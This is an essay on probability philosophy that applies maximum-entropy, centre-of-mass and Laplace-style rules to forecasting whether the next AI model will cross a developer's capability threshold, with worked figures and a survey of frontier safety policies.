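# Indifference and maximum-entropy priors for forecasting AI capability thresholds from few cases

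## The forecasting problem and the ideas it needs

A capability threshold is a level of AI ability, such as being able to do all the work of a research team, that a developer specifies in advance because a system at that level could do serious harm without new safeguards. Forecasters want to know how likely the next system is to reach it, but their evidence is usually a handful of systems that fell short and few or none that crossed. Evidence that thin may narrow the probability only to a range, say between 0 and 0.26. Objective Bayesianism, a school in the philosophy of probability, says that someone who must still name one number should choose the number in the range closest to even odds, which here is 0.26. This advice sounds cautious and is simple to apply, but it fits poorly with a technology whose abilities keep growing, and that poor fit accounts for much of the difficulty.

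### Thresholds in force in late 2026

Twelve developers had published safety policies by the time METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, compared such policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. METR defines a capability threshold generally as a point at which some specific ability would pose severe risk and require new mitigations. The companies' more specific definitions differ considerably.

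One of the most exact versions is the threshold for automated research set by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. It appears in version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July and which Anthropic (2026) still listed as current on 2 December. A model can cross the threshold in either of two ways. The first is to be able to replace all of the company's research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost, meaning within a factor of five. The second is a "dramatic acceleration" in AI progress, which means that Anthropic observes or expects capabilities to advance at twice the rate it would see without significant help from AI, and that automation of research plausibly accounts for a substantial part of the doubling. "Twice the rate" means as much progress in one year as the baseline would bring in two. If an ordinary year multiplied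 effective scale (computing power times the efficiency of the algorithms) by 9, a doubled year would multiply it by about 81.

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, calls its capability thresholds Critical Capability Levels and defines each as the minimal set of abilities a model needs for some foreseeable path to severe harm. A model reaches the level for automated machine-learning research when it can "fully automate the work of any team of researchers at Google" that works on improving AI, at roughly comparable cost. Google also sets alert thresholds, designed to flag that a model may reach a critical level before the next full assessment, so it already has to make a rough forecast to run the framework.

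OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes two levels of capability: High capability could amplify existing pathways to severe harm, and Critical capability could open unprecedented ones. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI does not deploy a High model until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. For a Critical model, it also requires safeguards during development, even if it doesn't plan to release the model. OpenAI (2026) confirmed in May that this framework remains the foundation of its approach.

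### Why there are so few crossings to count

Companies began setting these thresholds only recently. Anthropic published its first policy in September 2023 and OpenAI in December, and Google DeepMind's *Frontier safety* page dates the first Google version to May 2024. The companies have also revised their thresholds. Rijo (2026), in *Google raises security to level 2+*, counted four editions of the Google framework in 23 months. Anthropic (2026) reworded its research threshold in April because readers could take "doubling" to mean either the pace of AI progress or the productivity of researchers. In May it revised its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. A model that fell short of a threshold as worded last year therefore does not automatically count as a case for this year's version.

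Models are also replaced quickly. The system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, the document in which Anthropic reports its safety tests, is dated 1 September 2026. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) announced the model's successor ten weeks later, on 9 November. Fast replacement produces more cases, but they are cases of different models, and nobody can release the same generation a hundred times to count how often it crosses a capability threshold.

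A developer crosses each threshold only once, so a forecaster never gets a mixed record on a single threshold from which to estimate a rate. In Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1, the company judged that the model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon, which is the company's first threshold in that domain. It judged that the model fell short of the second, which concerns replacing the rare experts needed for novel weapons. There is therefore nothing left to forecast about Anthropic's first threshold, and its record on the second contains only negative judgments. Pooling several thresholds or companies gives more crossings but mixes unlike cases.

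Even the noes can be soft. In February 2026 Anthropic found Claude Opus 4.6 to be below the research threshold it then used, but added that confidently ruling the threshold out was getting harder and took more subjective judgement than it would like. By autumn, informed people disagreed openly:

- Anthropic, in the September system card, placed Mythos 5.1 well below its human researchers and saw AI progress inside the company as in line with current trends.
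- In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluators thought it plausible that the company's July models had already crossed its early-warning threshold.
- A wider METR study put recent progress at roughly twice its earlier rate, with a range of about 1.3 to 3, as Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, relays the figures.
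- Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, read that study as showing that Anthropic had already crossed. She also quoted the company's stock-market filing, in which it wrote that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

Anthropic did not declare in November that Mythos 5.2 had crossed the threshold, a decision that Mowshowitz (2026) disputes in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. They disagree partly because the definition covers both replacing the staff and acceleration. METR (2026) thought it unlikely that Mythos 5.2 could fully automate AI research, which bears on the first but leaves the second open. Outsiders cannot easily settle the question because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Some verdicts are also neither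 yes nor no. For example, after rating earlier models High for cyber capability, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out the Critical level.

### Ten models and an eleventh

An invented example leaves out most of these complications. A developer has tested ten successive models against one threshold whose wording never changed, and every verdict was a clear no. What is the chance that the eleventh model will cross the threshold?

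One might say the chance is zero because none of the ten crossed the threshold, or one half because the eleventh will either cross it or not. Laplace's rule of succession, an eighteenth-century formula for such runs, gives 1/12. To understand why these answers differ, we have to ask what kind of number the answer should be.

The forecasting problem requires a credence, which is a degree of belief expressed as a probability, whereas a physical frequency is how often an event happens over many trials. Suppose a bent coin's long-run frequency of heads is either 0.7 or 0.3, and nobody knows which. A credence of 0.5 that the next toss will land heads is sensible, even though the frequency is not 0.5. A hundred tosses would change that credence but not the coin's long-run frequency. Similarly, a forecaster can accept that 0 out of 10 models succeeded without being certain that the eleventh will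 fail.

The usual reason for giving the coin a probability of 0.5 is the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probability to each possibility when nothing favours one over another. If a prize is behind one of three identical doors, each door gets 1/3. Before the first test, a forecaster who knew nothing about the models or the threshold might likewise give "crosses" and "does not cross" 1/2 each. After ten results of "does not cross", the evidence favours one answer, so the principle in its plain form no longer applies.

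The philosopher Jon Williamson extends the idea to cases like this. On the University of Kent's *Objective Bayesianism* page, he sets out three norms for rational belief. First, credences should obey the laws of probability. Second, if someone establishes that the physical chance lies in a certain set, her credence should be in that set or be an average of its members. For the bent coin, that means anywhere from 0.3 to 0.7. Third, she should be equivocal, holding credences near 0 or 1 only where the other two norms force her to. A premiss is a statement of what the evidence establishes, such as "the chance that the eleventh model crosses lies between 0 and 0.26". Williamson does not think that evidence always singles out one rational set of beliefs, but for a single yes-or-no event and an interval that includes its endpoints, exactly one number in the interval is closest to 1/2.

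### Measuring evenness and scoring forecasts

"Equivocal" becomes exact with the help of entropy, a measure of how evenly a probability distribution is spread. For an event with probability p it is

H(p) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p).

An event that is certain to happen, or certain not to, has entropy 0. A fair coin toss has entropy log 2 (about 0.69 with natural logarithms), the maximum for a yes-or-no event. For an event with probability p, the slope of entropy is log((1 − p)/p), which is positive when p is below 1/2, so entropy rises as p goes from 0 to 1/2. If the evidence restricts p to an interval below 1/2, the upper end of that interval therefore has the greatest entropy. The maximum entropy principle is to adopt the most evenly spread distribution that the evidence allows, so it assigns a probability of 0.26 when the evidence shows only that p is between 0 and 0.26.

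Log loss and the Brier score are two standard ways to grade a probability forecast once the outcome is known, and lower is better on both. Log loss is minus the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. If a forecaster gave the eleventh model a 0.26 probability of crossing and it crossed, the log loss would be −log 0.26, or 1.35. The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, counting a crossing as 1 and a failure as 0, so the same forecaster would score 0.74 squared, or 0.55.

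| Stated probability | Entropy | Log loss if the model crosses | Log loss if it does not | Brier score if it crosses | Brier score if it does not |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.26 | 0.57 | 1.35 | 0.30 | 0.55 | 0.07 |
| 0.05 | 0.20 | 3.00 | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.003 |
| 0.01 | 0.06 | 4.61 | 0.01 | 0.98 | 0.0001 |

Under both the Brier score and log loss, a forecaster minimises her expected penalty by stating her real credence. Suppose that credence is q and she states p. Her expected Brier score is (p − q)² + q(1 − q). Only the first term depends on p, and it is zero when p = q. Expected log loss is also lowest at p = q, where it equals the entropy H(q). A truthful forecaster whose credence is close to 1/2 therefore expects a mediocre score.

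The penalties diverge for forecast probabilities near 0 or 1, because the Brier score for one event never exceeds 1 but log loss has no upper limit. A forecaster who copied the raw frequency from the ten-model record and gave a probability of 0 would receive an infinite log loss if the eleventh model crossed the threshold.

### Does the order of the cases matter?

Many rules for learning from a run of cases assume exchangeability, meaning that the order of the cases carries no information. The standard example is drawing coloured balls from a well-shaken urn. Drawing red, red, blue is as probable as drawing blue, red, red, so only the count of each colour matters.

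Exchangeability fits successive AI models badly. Suppose that abilities persist, so that once one model has crossed the threshold, every later model is above it too. For two models in a row, "no, then yes" can then happen, but "yes, then no" cannot. Exchangeability requires both orders to have the same probability, so both must have probability zero. After ten models that failed to cross, it would therefore be certain that the eleventh fails too, which is absurd. The fix is to stop counting at the first crossing and assume that each new release has the same unknown chance of crossing if none before it has. This version is coherent, but it still treats the eleventh release as no more likely to cross than the first was, which few people who follow AI would accept without argument.

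The problem of the eleventh model breaks into three questions, each of which takes the previous answer as given. What bounds do ten noes put on the chance of a yes, and how firm are those bounds? Given the bounds, should a forecaster adopt a single number, and if so, which one? What happens to the answer if the models have been getting steadily better?

The last of these can matter a lot, as adding scores to the invented example shows. Suppose the threshold is 90 points on some test, and the ten models scored 5, 14, 23 and so on in steps of nine, up to 86. All ten verdicts are still "no", but the next score in the sequence would be 95, which is above the threshold. A forecaster who sees the scores therefore has good reason to give very different odds on the eleventh model from one who sees only the verdicts. The same thing can happen with any graded measure of ability, such as a model's time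 horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that the model completes half the time.

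## From a few cases to an interval, and from the interval to one number

Ten noes in a row are possible under any chance of crossing below 1. Even if each model had a 0.9 chance of crossing, such a run would occur once in ten billion tries. To get an upper bound from the record, a forecaster has to decide how improbable a run of noes must be under a given chance of crossing before she rejects that chance. Jon Williamson's procedure turns the bound into a single credence, which for the invented developer with ten failed models equals the bound.

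### How ten noes become a premiss

Williamson's norms apply in order: the probability laws, then calibration to evidence, then equivocation. For a single yes-or-no event, the probability laws require only that a forecaster who gives 0.26 to "crosses" give 0.74 to "does not cross". Most of the constraint comes from calibration. In *Objective Bayesianism, Bayesian conditionalisation and voluntarism*, Williamson (2009) uses the example of someone who knows only that rain follows between 70 and 80% of days like today. Her credence in rain tomorrow should lie between 0.7 and 0.8. If she has frequencies for several classes of day, she should use the one for the narrowest class that includes today. Likewise, a forecaster who knew how often models the size of the eleventh cross the threshold would have to use that frequency instead of the one for models in general.

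The ten-model record is only a small sample, so it doesn't give the forecaster a known frequency. Williamson (2023), in *Where do we stand on maximal entropy?*, instead uses a confidence interval, a range computed from a sample by a method that captures the true value in a stated share of cases. The forecaster takes the narrowest interval within which she is prepared to infer that the chance lies. For each future case, she then adds the premise that her credence must lie in this interval.

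For ten noes the calculation is short. Suppose that every model has the same chance p of crossing and that the results are independent. Ten noes in a row then have probability (1 − p)^10. At 95% confidence, the forecaster rejects every value of p that would make such a run less than 5% probable. The largest value left satisfies

(1 − p)^10 = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/10) ≈ 0.26.

The premise is therefore that the chance lies between 0 and 0.26. This bound is one-sided because ten noes give no reason to exclude low chances. The common two-sided method, which reserves 2.5% for each end, would give an upper bound of 0.31 from the same record.

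The 95% describes the method, not this particular interval. If forecasters used the method on many such records, the bound would be at or above the true chance at least 95% of the time. Williamson's premise is stronger, because it requires a forecaster to treat the bound as established and ignore the remaining 5%. If she instead had a credence of 0.95 that the chance is below 0.26, and let the chance be anything up to 1 otherwise, her credence in a crossing could be as high as 0.95 × 0.26 + 0.05 × 1, or about 0.30.

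### Why the permitted set has no gaps

Suppose the developer has already tested the eleventh model but hasn't revealed the result. The chance that the model crossed the threshold is now either 0 or 1. If a forecaster's credence had to equal one of the possible chances, she would have to be certain of one result or the other, with no reason to pick either. Landes and Masterton (2016), in *Invariant Equivocation*, use a case like this to explain why Williamson admits any average of the possible chances as a credence, as he does with the bent coin. Here that allows any number from 0 to 1.

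A set is convex if it contains everything between any two of its members. Convexity also helps to secure a single answer, because the graph of entropy bends downwards everywhere and so has exactly one highest point on a convex set that includes its edges. If the only permitted credences were 0.3 and 0.7, they would tie for the highest entropy. The philosopher Gregory Wheeler objected that some evidence imposes constraints that are not convex, and Williamson lists his own 2012 reply among his *Foundations of Probability Articles*. The dispute doesn't affect the ten-model example, because the range from 0 to 0.26 has no gaps.

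### The most equivocal point depends on the confidence level

The physicist Edwin Jaynes proposed the maximum entropy principle in 1957, arguing that the distribution with the greatest entropy is "maximally noncommittal with regard to missing information". Entropy is the sum of −p log p over the possible outcomes. If an experiment has four possible outcomes and someone knows only that one of them has probability 0.1, Williamson tells her to divide the remaining 0.9 equally, giving 0.3 to each of the others. For a yes-or-no event whose probability is known only to lie in an interval, the principle gives the value in the interval closest to 1/2. This is 0.7 for the interval from 0.7 to 0.8, 0.3 for the interval from 0.2 to 0.3, and 1/2 for any interval that includes 1/2.

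Not everyone finds this natural. Williamson argues in his 2010 book that a doctor who knows only that a patient's chance of having a disease is between 0.1 and 0.4 should settle on 0.4. The mathematician Olle Häggström, reviewing the book in *How objective is objective Bayesianism*, admits that he first took the suggestion for a joke. He objects that the number changes when the doctor divides "healthy" into finer states.

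Even with the outcomes fixed at "crosses" and "does not cross", the forecast depends heavily on the confidence level. The bound from ten noes is 0.21 at 90% confidence, 0.26 at 95% and 0.37 at 99%. Just above 99.9% it passes 1/2, and the forecast returns to 1/2, its value before any tests. Forecasters who agree on all ten results and on every norm can therefore report anything from 0.21 to 0.5. Oddly, a forecaster who demands stronger evidence before ruling anything out ends up with a higher forecast.

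The confidence level also controls how quickly a forecaster learns. At 95%, four straight noes give an upper bound of 0.53, so the interval still contains 1/2 and her credence stays there. A fifth no lowers both the bound and her credence to 0.45. She would need 59 straight noes to reach 0.05.

Williamson admits that the endpoints of such intervals are somewhat arbitrary, and he uses this to argue against keeping the whole interval as one's belief. In a related argument, which he summarises in *Foundations of Probability Articles*, a forecaster has good reasons to express a further level of uncertainty however she expresses the first, so giving an interval only raises doubts about that interval. But the arbitrariness is at least as serious a problem for his own rule. His forecaster adopts the interval's upper end, so any change in the confidence level directly changes her credence. Someone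 who keeps the interval has the same arbitrary upper end, but her forecast doesn't depend on it alone.

Williamson could answer that the choice of a confidence level belongs to statistics, since in his account statistical inference supplies the premisses to which his logic is then applied. This separation has an advantage, because a statistician who sees that the models are improving can use a method that does not treat them as exchangeable. But the choice of level is still just as arbitrary. Häggström complains that Williamson treats the step from evidence to constraints as a black box, and in the ten-model example that step determines the whole forecast.

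Williamson has not always applied equivocation to confidence intervals. In a footnote to his 2009 paper, he wrote that if the interval from 0.7 to 0.8 is a confidence interval, then 0.75 is the most plausible value of the chance. Calibration would then arguably require 0.75, with no range left to equivocate over. In 2023 he applied equivocation to the same interval, this time obtained from a sample, and got 0.7. The 2009 suggestion would not fix the ten-model forecast anyway. The chance that best fits ten failures is 0, not the middle of the interval, and a forecaster who adopted it would be certain that the eleventh model will fail.

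### Averaging the permitted chances instead

Masterton (2015), in *Equivocation for the Objective Bayesian*, accepts that credences should fit the evidence and be equivocal, but applies equivocation to a different object. He spreads belief evenly over the possible values of the chance and adopts their average as the credence. For the interval from 0 to 0.26, that is

(1/0.26) ∫₀^0.26 p dp = 0.13.

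Landes and Masterton show that this amounts to an older rule, which selects the centre of mass of the permitted set, the point where a flat sheet of that shape would balance. Williamson's rule and Masterton's both maximise an entropy, but Williamson uses the entropy of the forecast itself, while Masterton uses the entropy of a distribution over the chances that the forecast is about.

The two answers nearly always differ. If the permitted set leaves out the perfectly even distribution, Williamson's rule selects a point on the edge of the set and Masterton's selects a point inside it. For example, one of four outcomes might have a chance between 0.7 and 0.9, and another might be impossible. Williamson's rule then gives 0.7 to the favoured outcome and 0.15 to each of the other two possible outcomes. Masterton's rule, which takes the centre of mass, gives about 0.78, 0.11 and 0.11. Landes and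 Masterton argue that someone estimating a chance would naturally pick a point inside the set. That seems right, because 0.26 is a strange estimate of a quantity that a forecaster knows only to lie between 0 and 0.26.

They also give an example in which one of three machines made a coin. Machine A makes coins whose chance of heads is between 0.48 and 0.52, machine B between 0.54 and 0.72, and machine C between 0.68 and 0.84. Williamson's rule gives heads a probability of 0.5, the same as if machine A were the only machine. Masterton's rule, which uses the centre of mass, gives about two thirds. Now suppose there are fifty machines of type C and one each of A and B. The coin almost certainly came from a type C machine, but both rules give the same answers as before because the set of possible chances hasn't changed. Landes and Masterton therefore revise Masterton's rule to spread belief over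 the 52 machines first and then over the chances for each machine, which gives 0.75.

The ten-model forecast has the same defect under both rules. Ten noes in a row have a probability of about 0.90 if the chance of crossing is 0.01, but only about 0.06 if it is 0.25, so the record favours 0.01 by a factor of sixteen. Masterton's average gives the two chances equal weight because it uses the ten results only to set the bound. If the forecaster instead starts by weighting every chance from 0 to 1 equally and then reweights each by the probability it gives the ten results, her average is 1/12, which is Laplace's answer. Unlike Masterton's average, this calculation doesn't depend on a confidence level. His average rises from 0.10 at 90% confidence to 0.18 at 99%, proportionally as wide a range as Williamson's.

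Masterton's rule handles the worry about endless levels of uncertainty better than Williamson's. A forecaster might be unsure how to spread her belief over the chances, so she spreads belief evenly over the possible ways of doing it. Landes and Masterton prove that averaging back down gives her the same number however many levels she adds. They argue that, on fairly mild assumptions, Williamson's forecaster would move from the edge of the interval to the centre of mass as soon as her language included statements about chances. But adding unrelated propositions to the language can shift the centre of mass, while it leaves the answer from Williamson's rule unchanged. They found no conclusive argument for either rule, though they expected the centre of mass to usually be the better choice.

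### When the eleventh result arrives

Suppose the eleventh model crosses. Williamson's forecaster does not adjust her old credence of 0.26. She goes back to the whole record, which is now one crossing in eleven, and finds the largest chance that would make so few crossings at least 5% probable:

(1 − p)^11 + 11p(1 − p)^10 = 0.05, so p ≈ 0.36.

Her credence that the twelfth model will cross is then 0.36. If the eleventh model had failed, it would have been 0.24.

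| Confidence level | Most equivocal point after ten noes | Mean of the permitted chances | Most equivocal point if the eleventh model fails | Most equivocal point if the eleventh model crosses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.21 | 0.10 | 0.19 | 0.31 |
| 95% | 0.26 | 0.13 | 0.24 | 0.36 |
| 99% | 0.37 | 0.18 | 0.34 | 0.47 |

The figures in the last column assume that the developer planned to test eleven models whatever happened, and that a later model can still fail after an earlier one has crossed. For a capability threshold, it's more realistic to suppose that testing stops at the first crossing. The bound then depends on the probability that the first crossing would take at least eleven models. That probability is (1 − p)^10, just as it was after ten noes, so the bound stays at 0.26. The same eleven results therefore give 0.36 or 0.26 depending on the developer's testing plan. Confidence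 bounds generally depend on such plans, which many Bayesians dislike. The observed sequence has probability p(1 − p)^10 under either plan, so a forecaster who weights the possible values of p by how well they predict the record gets the same answer for both.

### The conflict with Bayesian conditioning

Most Bayesians update by conditioning. After learning e, their new credence in A is their old credence that A and e are both true, divided by their old credence in e. Awkwardly, if they start from a maximum-entropy prior, verdicts on earlier models can leave their credence about the next one unchanged. A forecaster with no evidence about eleven models would give each of the 2,048 possible sequences of yes-or-no verdicts the same probability. Ten noes leave two sequences, one ending in a yes and one in a no, which are still equally probable. Her credence that the next model crosses the threshold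 is therefore 1/2, as it would be after a thousand noes.

Williamson discusses the same objection with ravens: a hundred black ones would leave the next at 1/2. His answer is that the forecaster should maximise entropy afresh when evidence arrives, and should not condition. He identifies four conditions that together guarantee that the two methods agree:

- The forecaster already had a credence in the new evidence.
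- The new evidence is consistent with what she knew.
- Her credences after conditioning still satisfy her old constraints.
- The evidence is "simple", meaning that the only new constraint it imposes is that she be certain of it.

Observing a hundred black ravens also requires a credence near 1 that the next raven is black, so the observation is not simple evidence. Likewise, ten cases that all came out "no" add the premise that the chance of a "yes" in the next case is at most 0.26.

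Williamson argues that whenever the methods disagree, conditioning is at fault. One of his examples, taken from Bacchus and colleagues, concerns a Scandinavian called Peterson. Someone has credence 0.2 that Peterson is a Swede and 0.8 that he is a Norwegian. She also has credence 0.2 that 80% of Scandinavians are Swedes, split equally between the case where Peterson is a Swede (0.1) and the case where he is a Norwegian (0.1). She then learns that 80% of Scandinavians are Swedes. Conditioning changes her credence that Peterson is a Swede to 0.1/0.2, or 0.5. Williamson thinks this "quite wrong", since calibration requires 0.8.

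Häggström replies that the statistic requires 0.8 only if Peterson is a random pick and she has no other clue to his nationality, such as his accent. Someone who believed that would not have divided the 0.2 equally in the first place. His reply is convincing because Williamson's update discards any real clues behind her starting credences, and if there were none, the mistake was in those credences. A forecaster could face a similar problem after seeing a model's poor test scores and then learning that 80% of models its size have crossed the threshold.

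Teddy Seidenfeld's example of a die shows that maximising entropy gives the sensible answer only after someone has decided which old constraints survive new evidence. Someone knows that a die's expected score is 3.5 and then learns that a particular roll came up even. Conditioning gives 1/3 each to 2, 4 and 6, which raises the expected score to 4. If she maximises entropy and keeps the constraint of 3.5, she gets 0.47, 0.32 and 0.22 instead. Williamson says that if the constraint still holds after the news, conditioning violates it, and that if it has lapsed, the evidence was not simple. But an average over all rolls doesn't apply to a roll she knows is even, so the constraint has surely lapsed, and maximising entropy without it gives 1/3 each again.

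Kenneth Friedman and Abner Shimony proved a more general conflict in 1971. Yu (2025), in *Maximum Entropy and Bayesian Conditioning Under Extended Space*, explains it with another die. Someone who knows nothing about the die gives each face a probability of 1/6. If she learns that its expected score is 5, maximum entropy gives faces 1 to 6 probabilities of about 0.02, 0.04, 0.07, 0.14, 0.25 and 0.48. If conditioning could produce this distribution, and the maximum-entropy distribution for every other expected score she might learn, her starting probabilities would have to be a weighted average of all the distributions she might end up with.

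That is impossible unless she was sure, before hearing anything, that the expected score would be exactly 3.5. For every other expected score, maximum entropy gives faces 1 and 6 together a higher probability than faces 3 and 4 together. With an expected score of 5, for example, the totals are 0.50 and 0.21. An average that includes such distributions therefore cannot give all six faces a probability of 1/6.

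In 1985, Brian Skyrms offered a way to reconcile the methods. A die's expected score is not an event in a single roll, so nobody can condition on it without a larger set of possibilities. Skyrms gave every sequence of N rolls equal probability and kept only those whose average was close to 5. As N grows, the proportions of the faces in the remaining sequences approach the maximum-entropy probabilities. Seidenfeld objected that this works only because almost every long sequence averages about 3.5, so an average close to 5 had almost no chance of occurring.

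Yu defends Skyrms, arguing that in an infinite space a probability of 1 does not exclude the alternatives, and that someone who learns that the expected score is 5 can still revise her beliefs. Yu also argues that any way of enlarging the set of possibilities comes with some distribution over future evidence. Yu concludes that the 1971 result is either harmless or a problem for every enlargement, and sees little reason to think one set of constraints is worse than another.

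For a forecaster with few cases, however, the differences between enlargements matter a great deal. Applied to AI models, Skyrms's method would make her practically certain, before any tests, that half of all models will cross the threshold. If ten models then failed to cross, her probability that the next one will cross would still be 1/2. An even spread over every chance from 0 to 1 also starts her at 1/2, but the same ten failures lower her probability to 1/12. Skyrms's method works for someone who learns the true chance outright, which a forecaster can't do from ten test results.

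The best-known argument for conditioning concerns bets. Paul Teller, who credited David Lewis with the idea, showed that if someone adopts any other updating rule in advance, a bookmaker can offer her a series of bets that loses money whatever happens. Williamson's forecaster can be made to lose money this way if she treats her credences as fair prices and the models as independent trials. At the 95% level, her price today for a ticket that pays $100 if the twelfth model crosses is $25.89. Once she knows the eleventh result, her price will be $36.44 if that model crossed and $23.84 if it failed. A bookmaker buys the ticket from her now and sells it back later, which gains him $10.55 or loses him $2.05. He also sells her, for $3.26, a ticket that pays $12.60 if the eleventh model crosses, so he finishes $1.21 ahead whether or not it does.

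Williamson replies that arguments of this kind would also fault someone who updates by conditioning. Suppose it is common knowledge that the coming evidence will not count against some claim. A bookmaker can then buy a bet on the claim from her now and sell it back at a higher price if her credence rises. Häggström answers that if she conditions and knew that her credence could only rise, she would already have raised it, so the bookmaker must know something that she doesn't. The bookmaker who bets on the twelfth model, by contrast, needs only the public record of ten noes and the forecaster's own rule.

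## Whether the most equivocal number is the safe choice

After ten negative cases, the most equivocal number is 0.26, which is also the highest probability of a crossing consistent with the evidence. Whether reporting it is the safe choice depends on what the forecaster wants to avoid: claiming knowledge she lacks, scoring badly, or leading a developer into a dangerous decision.

### Bias and common sense

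Jaynes's original reason for maximising entropy was that it avoids claiming too much. In a passage that Williamson quotes, he calls the maximum-entropy distribution "the only unbiased assignment we can make", because any other would assume information that we do not have. This is persuasive when there is no evidence at all, since a forecaster who gave an unfamiliar threshold a probability of 0.7 would owe us a reason, but it is less persuasive when the evidence confines the probability to an interval. Suppose one forecaster knows only that the chance lies between 0 and 0.26, while another has established that it is exactly 0.26. If they maximise entropy, both report 0.26, although establishing the exact figure takes far more evidence than establishing the interval.

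Reporting 0.26 is as noncommittal about the outcome as the evidence permits, but it is also the most extreme opinion about the chance. Jaynes did not face this conflict because he rejected the idea of physical chances. Williamson's version relies on them, so he needs a reason to be noncommittal about the outcome when that means taking an extreme view of the chance.

The mathematicians Jeff Paris and Alena Vencovská gave a different kind of argument in 1990. They listed common-sense requirements for any method that turns constraints into a single probability distribution. For example, renaming the outcomes or adding evidence about an unrelated subject should make no difference. They proved that only maximising entropy meets all the requirements.

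One of these, obstinacy, requires a forecaster to keep her credences when she learns something they already satisfy. Adopting the middle of the interval violates it. If she knows that the chance is between 0 and 0.26, her credence is 0.13. If she then learns that the chance is at least 0.06, which 0.13 already satisfies, her credence moves to 0.16, whereas the most equivocal number stays at 0.26. But moving to 0.16 seems reasonable, because she has ruled out the lowest chances and her estimate of the chance should go up. Obstinacy is compelling only to someone who has already decided that a credence should not be an estimate of the chance.

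Williamson accepts that neither argument will move someone who thinks that evidence is the only constraint on belief. For that person, every number from 0 to 0.26 is equally rational. The axioms describe how a method for choosing among these numbers should behave, but she sees no need for a method. Telling her that 0.26 is unbiased doesn't help either, because she sees nothing wrong with reporting 0.1. Williamson therefore looks to the consequences of holding a belief for a reason to prefer one number.

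### The guarantee against the worst case

Suppose that a forecaster states a probability q, and that the true chance p is whichever value in the interval [a, b] gives her the highest expected penalty. Assume that b is below 1/2. Her expected log loss is

L(p, q) = −p log q − (1 − p) log(1 − q).

For a fixed q, her expected loss is linear in p, with slope log((1 − q)/q). If q is below 1/2, the slope is positive, so her expected loss is highest at p = b. That loss, L(b, q), is lowest at q = b, because stating the true chance minimizes expected log loss, and its value there is the entropy H(b). If she states exactly 1/2, her expected loss is log 2 whatever the chance is, which is more than H(b). If she states a number above 1/2, the slope is negative, so her expected loss is highest at p = a, where it exceeds log 2. The number with the lowest worst-case expected loss is therefore b, the most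 equivocal number in the interval.

The Brier score leads to the same answer. Its expected value, p(1 − 2q) + q², is also linear in p and increases with p when q is below 1/2. The worst chance is again b, where the best forecast is b and the expected score is b(1 − b). Any forecast of 1/2 or more has a higher worst-case score, at least 1/4.

If the probability is between 0 and 0.26, a forecaster who states 0.26 has an expected log loss of at most 0.57. The maximum is 0.63 if she states 0.13 and 0.82 if she states 0.05.

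Flemming Topsøe published the log-loss version of this result in 1979. Grünwald and Dawid (2004), in *Game Theory, Maximum Entropy, Minimum Discrepancy and Robust Bayesian Decision Theory*, extended it to a wide range of other penalties. They define the entropy for a given penalty as the lowest expected penalty available to someone who knows the chance. For log loss that is the usual H(p), and for the Brier score it is p(1 − p). Under fairly general conditions, the best choice for the distribution with the greatest entropy also has the lowest worst-case expected penalty. Their forecaster may state numbers outside the permitted interval, so they prove rather than assume that the best number lies inside it. They present this as a mathematical result without recommending the rule, and note that all minimax methods have problems.

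One limitation is that the choice depends only on the ends of the interval, because the expected loss is linear in p. The forecaster would state 0.26 even if she knew that the chance was either 0 or 0.26.

Williamson also has to explain why someone with no bets and no score should care about log loss. He argues that people rarely know in advance which decisions will depend on a belief, so they need a default penalty. He proposes five conditions for it. Fully believing the truth carries no penalty, and the penalty grows as one's credence in the truth falls. The penalty depends only on that credence. Penalties on independent subjects add up, and the set of alternatives the truth belonged to makes no difference. Only log loss and its multiples meet all five. The Brier score violates the additivity condition, but this doesn't matter for a yes-or-no event because both penalties select b.

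More importantly, the conditions don't depend on which outcome occurred. A credence of 0.26 in the actual outcome receives the same penalty whether that outcome was a dangerous crossing or a harmless failure.

Landes and Williamson (2013), in *Objective Bayesianism and the Maximum Entropy Principle*, use worst-case expected loss to justify all three of Williamson's norms, without first assuming that credences obey the probability laws. A forecaster who gives 0.26 to "crosses" but only 0.60 to "does not cross" could raise the latter to 0.74, which lowers her loss if the model does not cross and leaves it unchanged if it does. If she states 0.40 for "crosses", which is outside the interval, her worst-case expected loss is 0.62 when it could be 0.57.

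With more than two outcomes, their argument yields a family of entropies that differ in how they weight the ways of dividing up the possibilities. To single out the standard entropy, they also require that enriching the language not change existing credences. A single yes-or-no event can be divided in only one informative way, so every entropy in the family gives 0.26. The argument unifies the norms, but it assumes that worst-case expected loss is the right thing to minimise.

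### Loss or regret

Part of a forecaster's expected loss is outside her control. If the chance of a crossing is 0.26, even someone who knows this expects a log loss of 0.57. If the chance is 0, that person expects no loss at all. Regret leaves out the unavoidable part and counts only what the forecaster loses by not knowing the chance:

regret = L(p, q) − H(p).

Grünwald and Dawid say that regret is often a natural penalty for statistical decisions, and their theorems also cover it. Minimising the worst-case regret gives a different number.

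Regret is zero when p = q and grows as p moves away from q in either direction, so the worst chance is at one end of the interval. A forecaster who states b has no regret if the chance is b, but a lot if it is a. As she lowers q, her regret at a falls and her regret at b rises. She does best where they are equal, and setting them equal gives

log((1 − q)/q) = (H(b) − H(a)) / (b − a).

The left side is the slope of the entropy curve at q, and the right side is the curve's average slope between a and b. Because the curve bends downwards everywhere, the two slopes can match only at a point strictly inside the interval. For the interval from 0 to 0.26, the right side is 0.573/0.26, or 2.20, so q is about 0.10. When the lower end is 0 and the upper end is small, q is close to 37% of the upper end.

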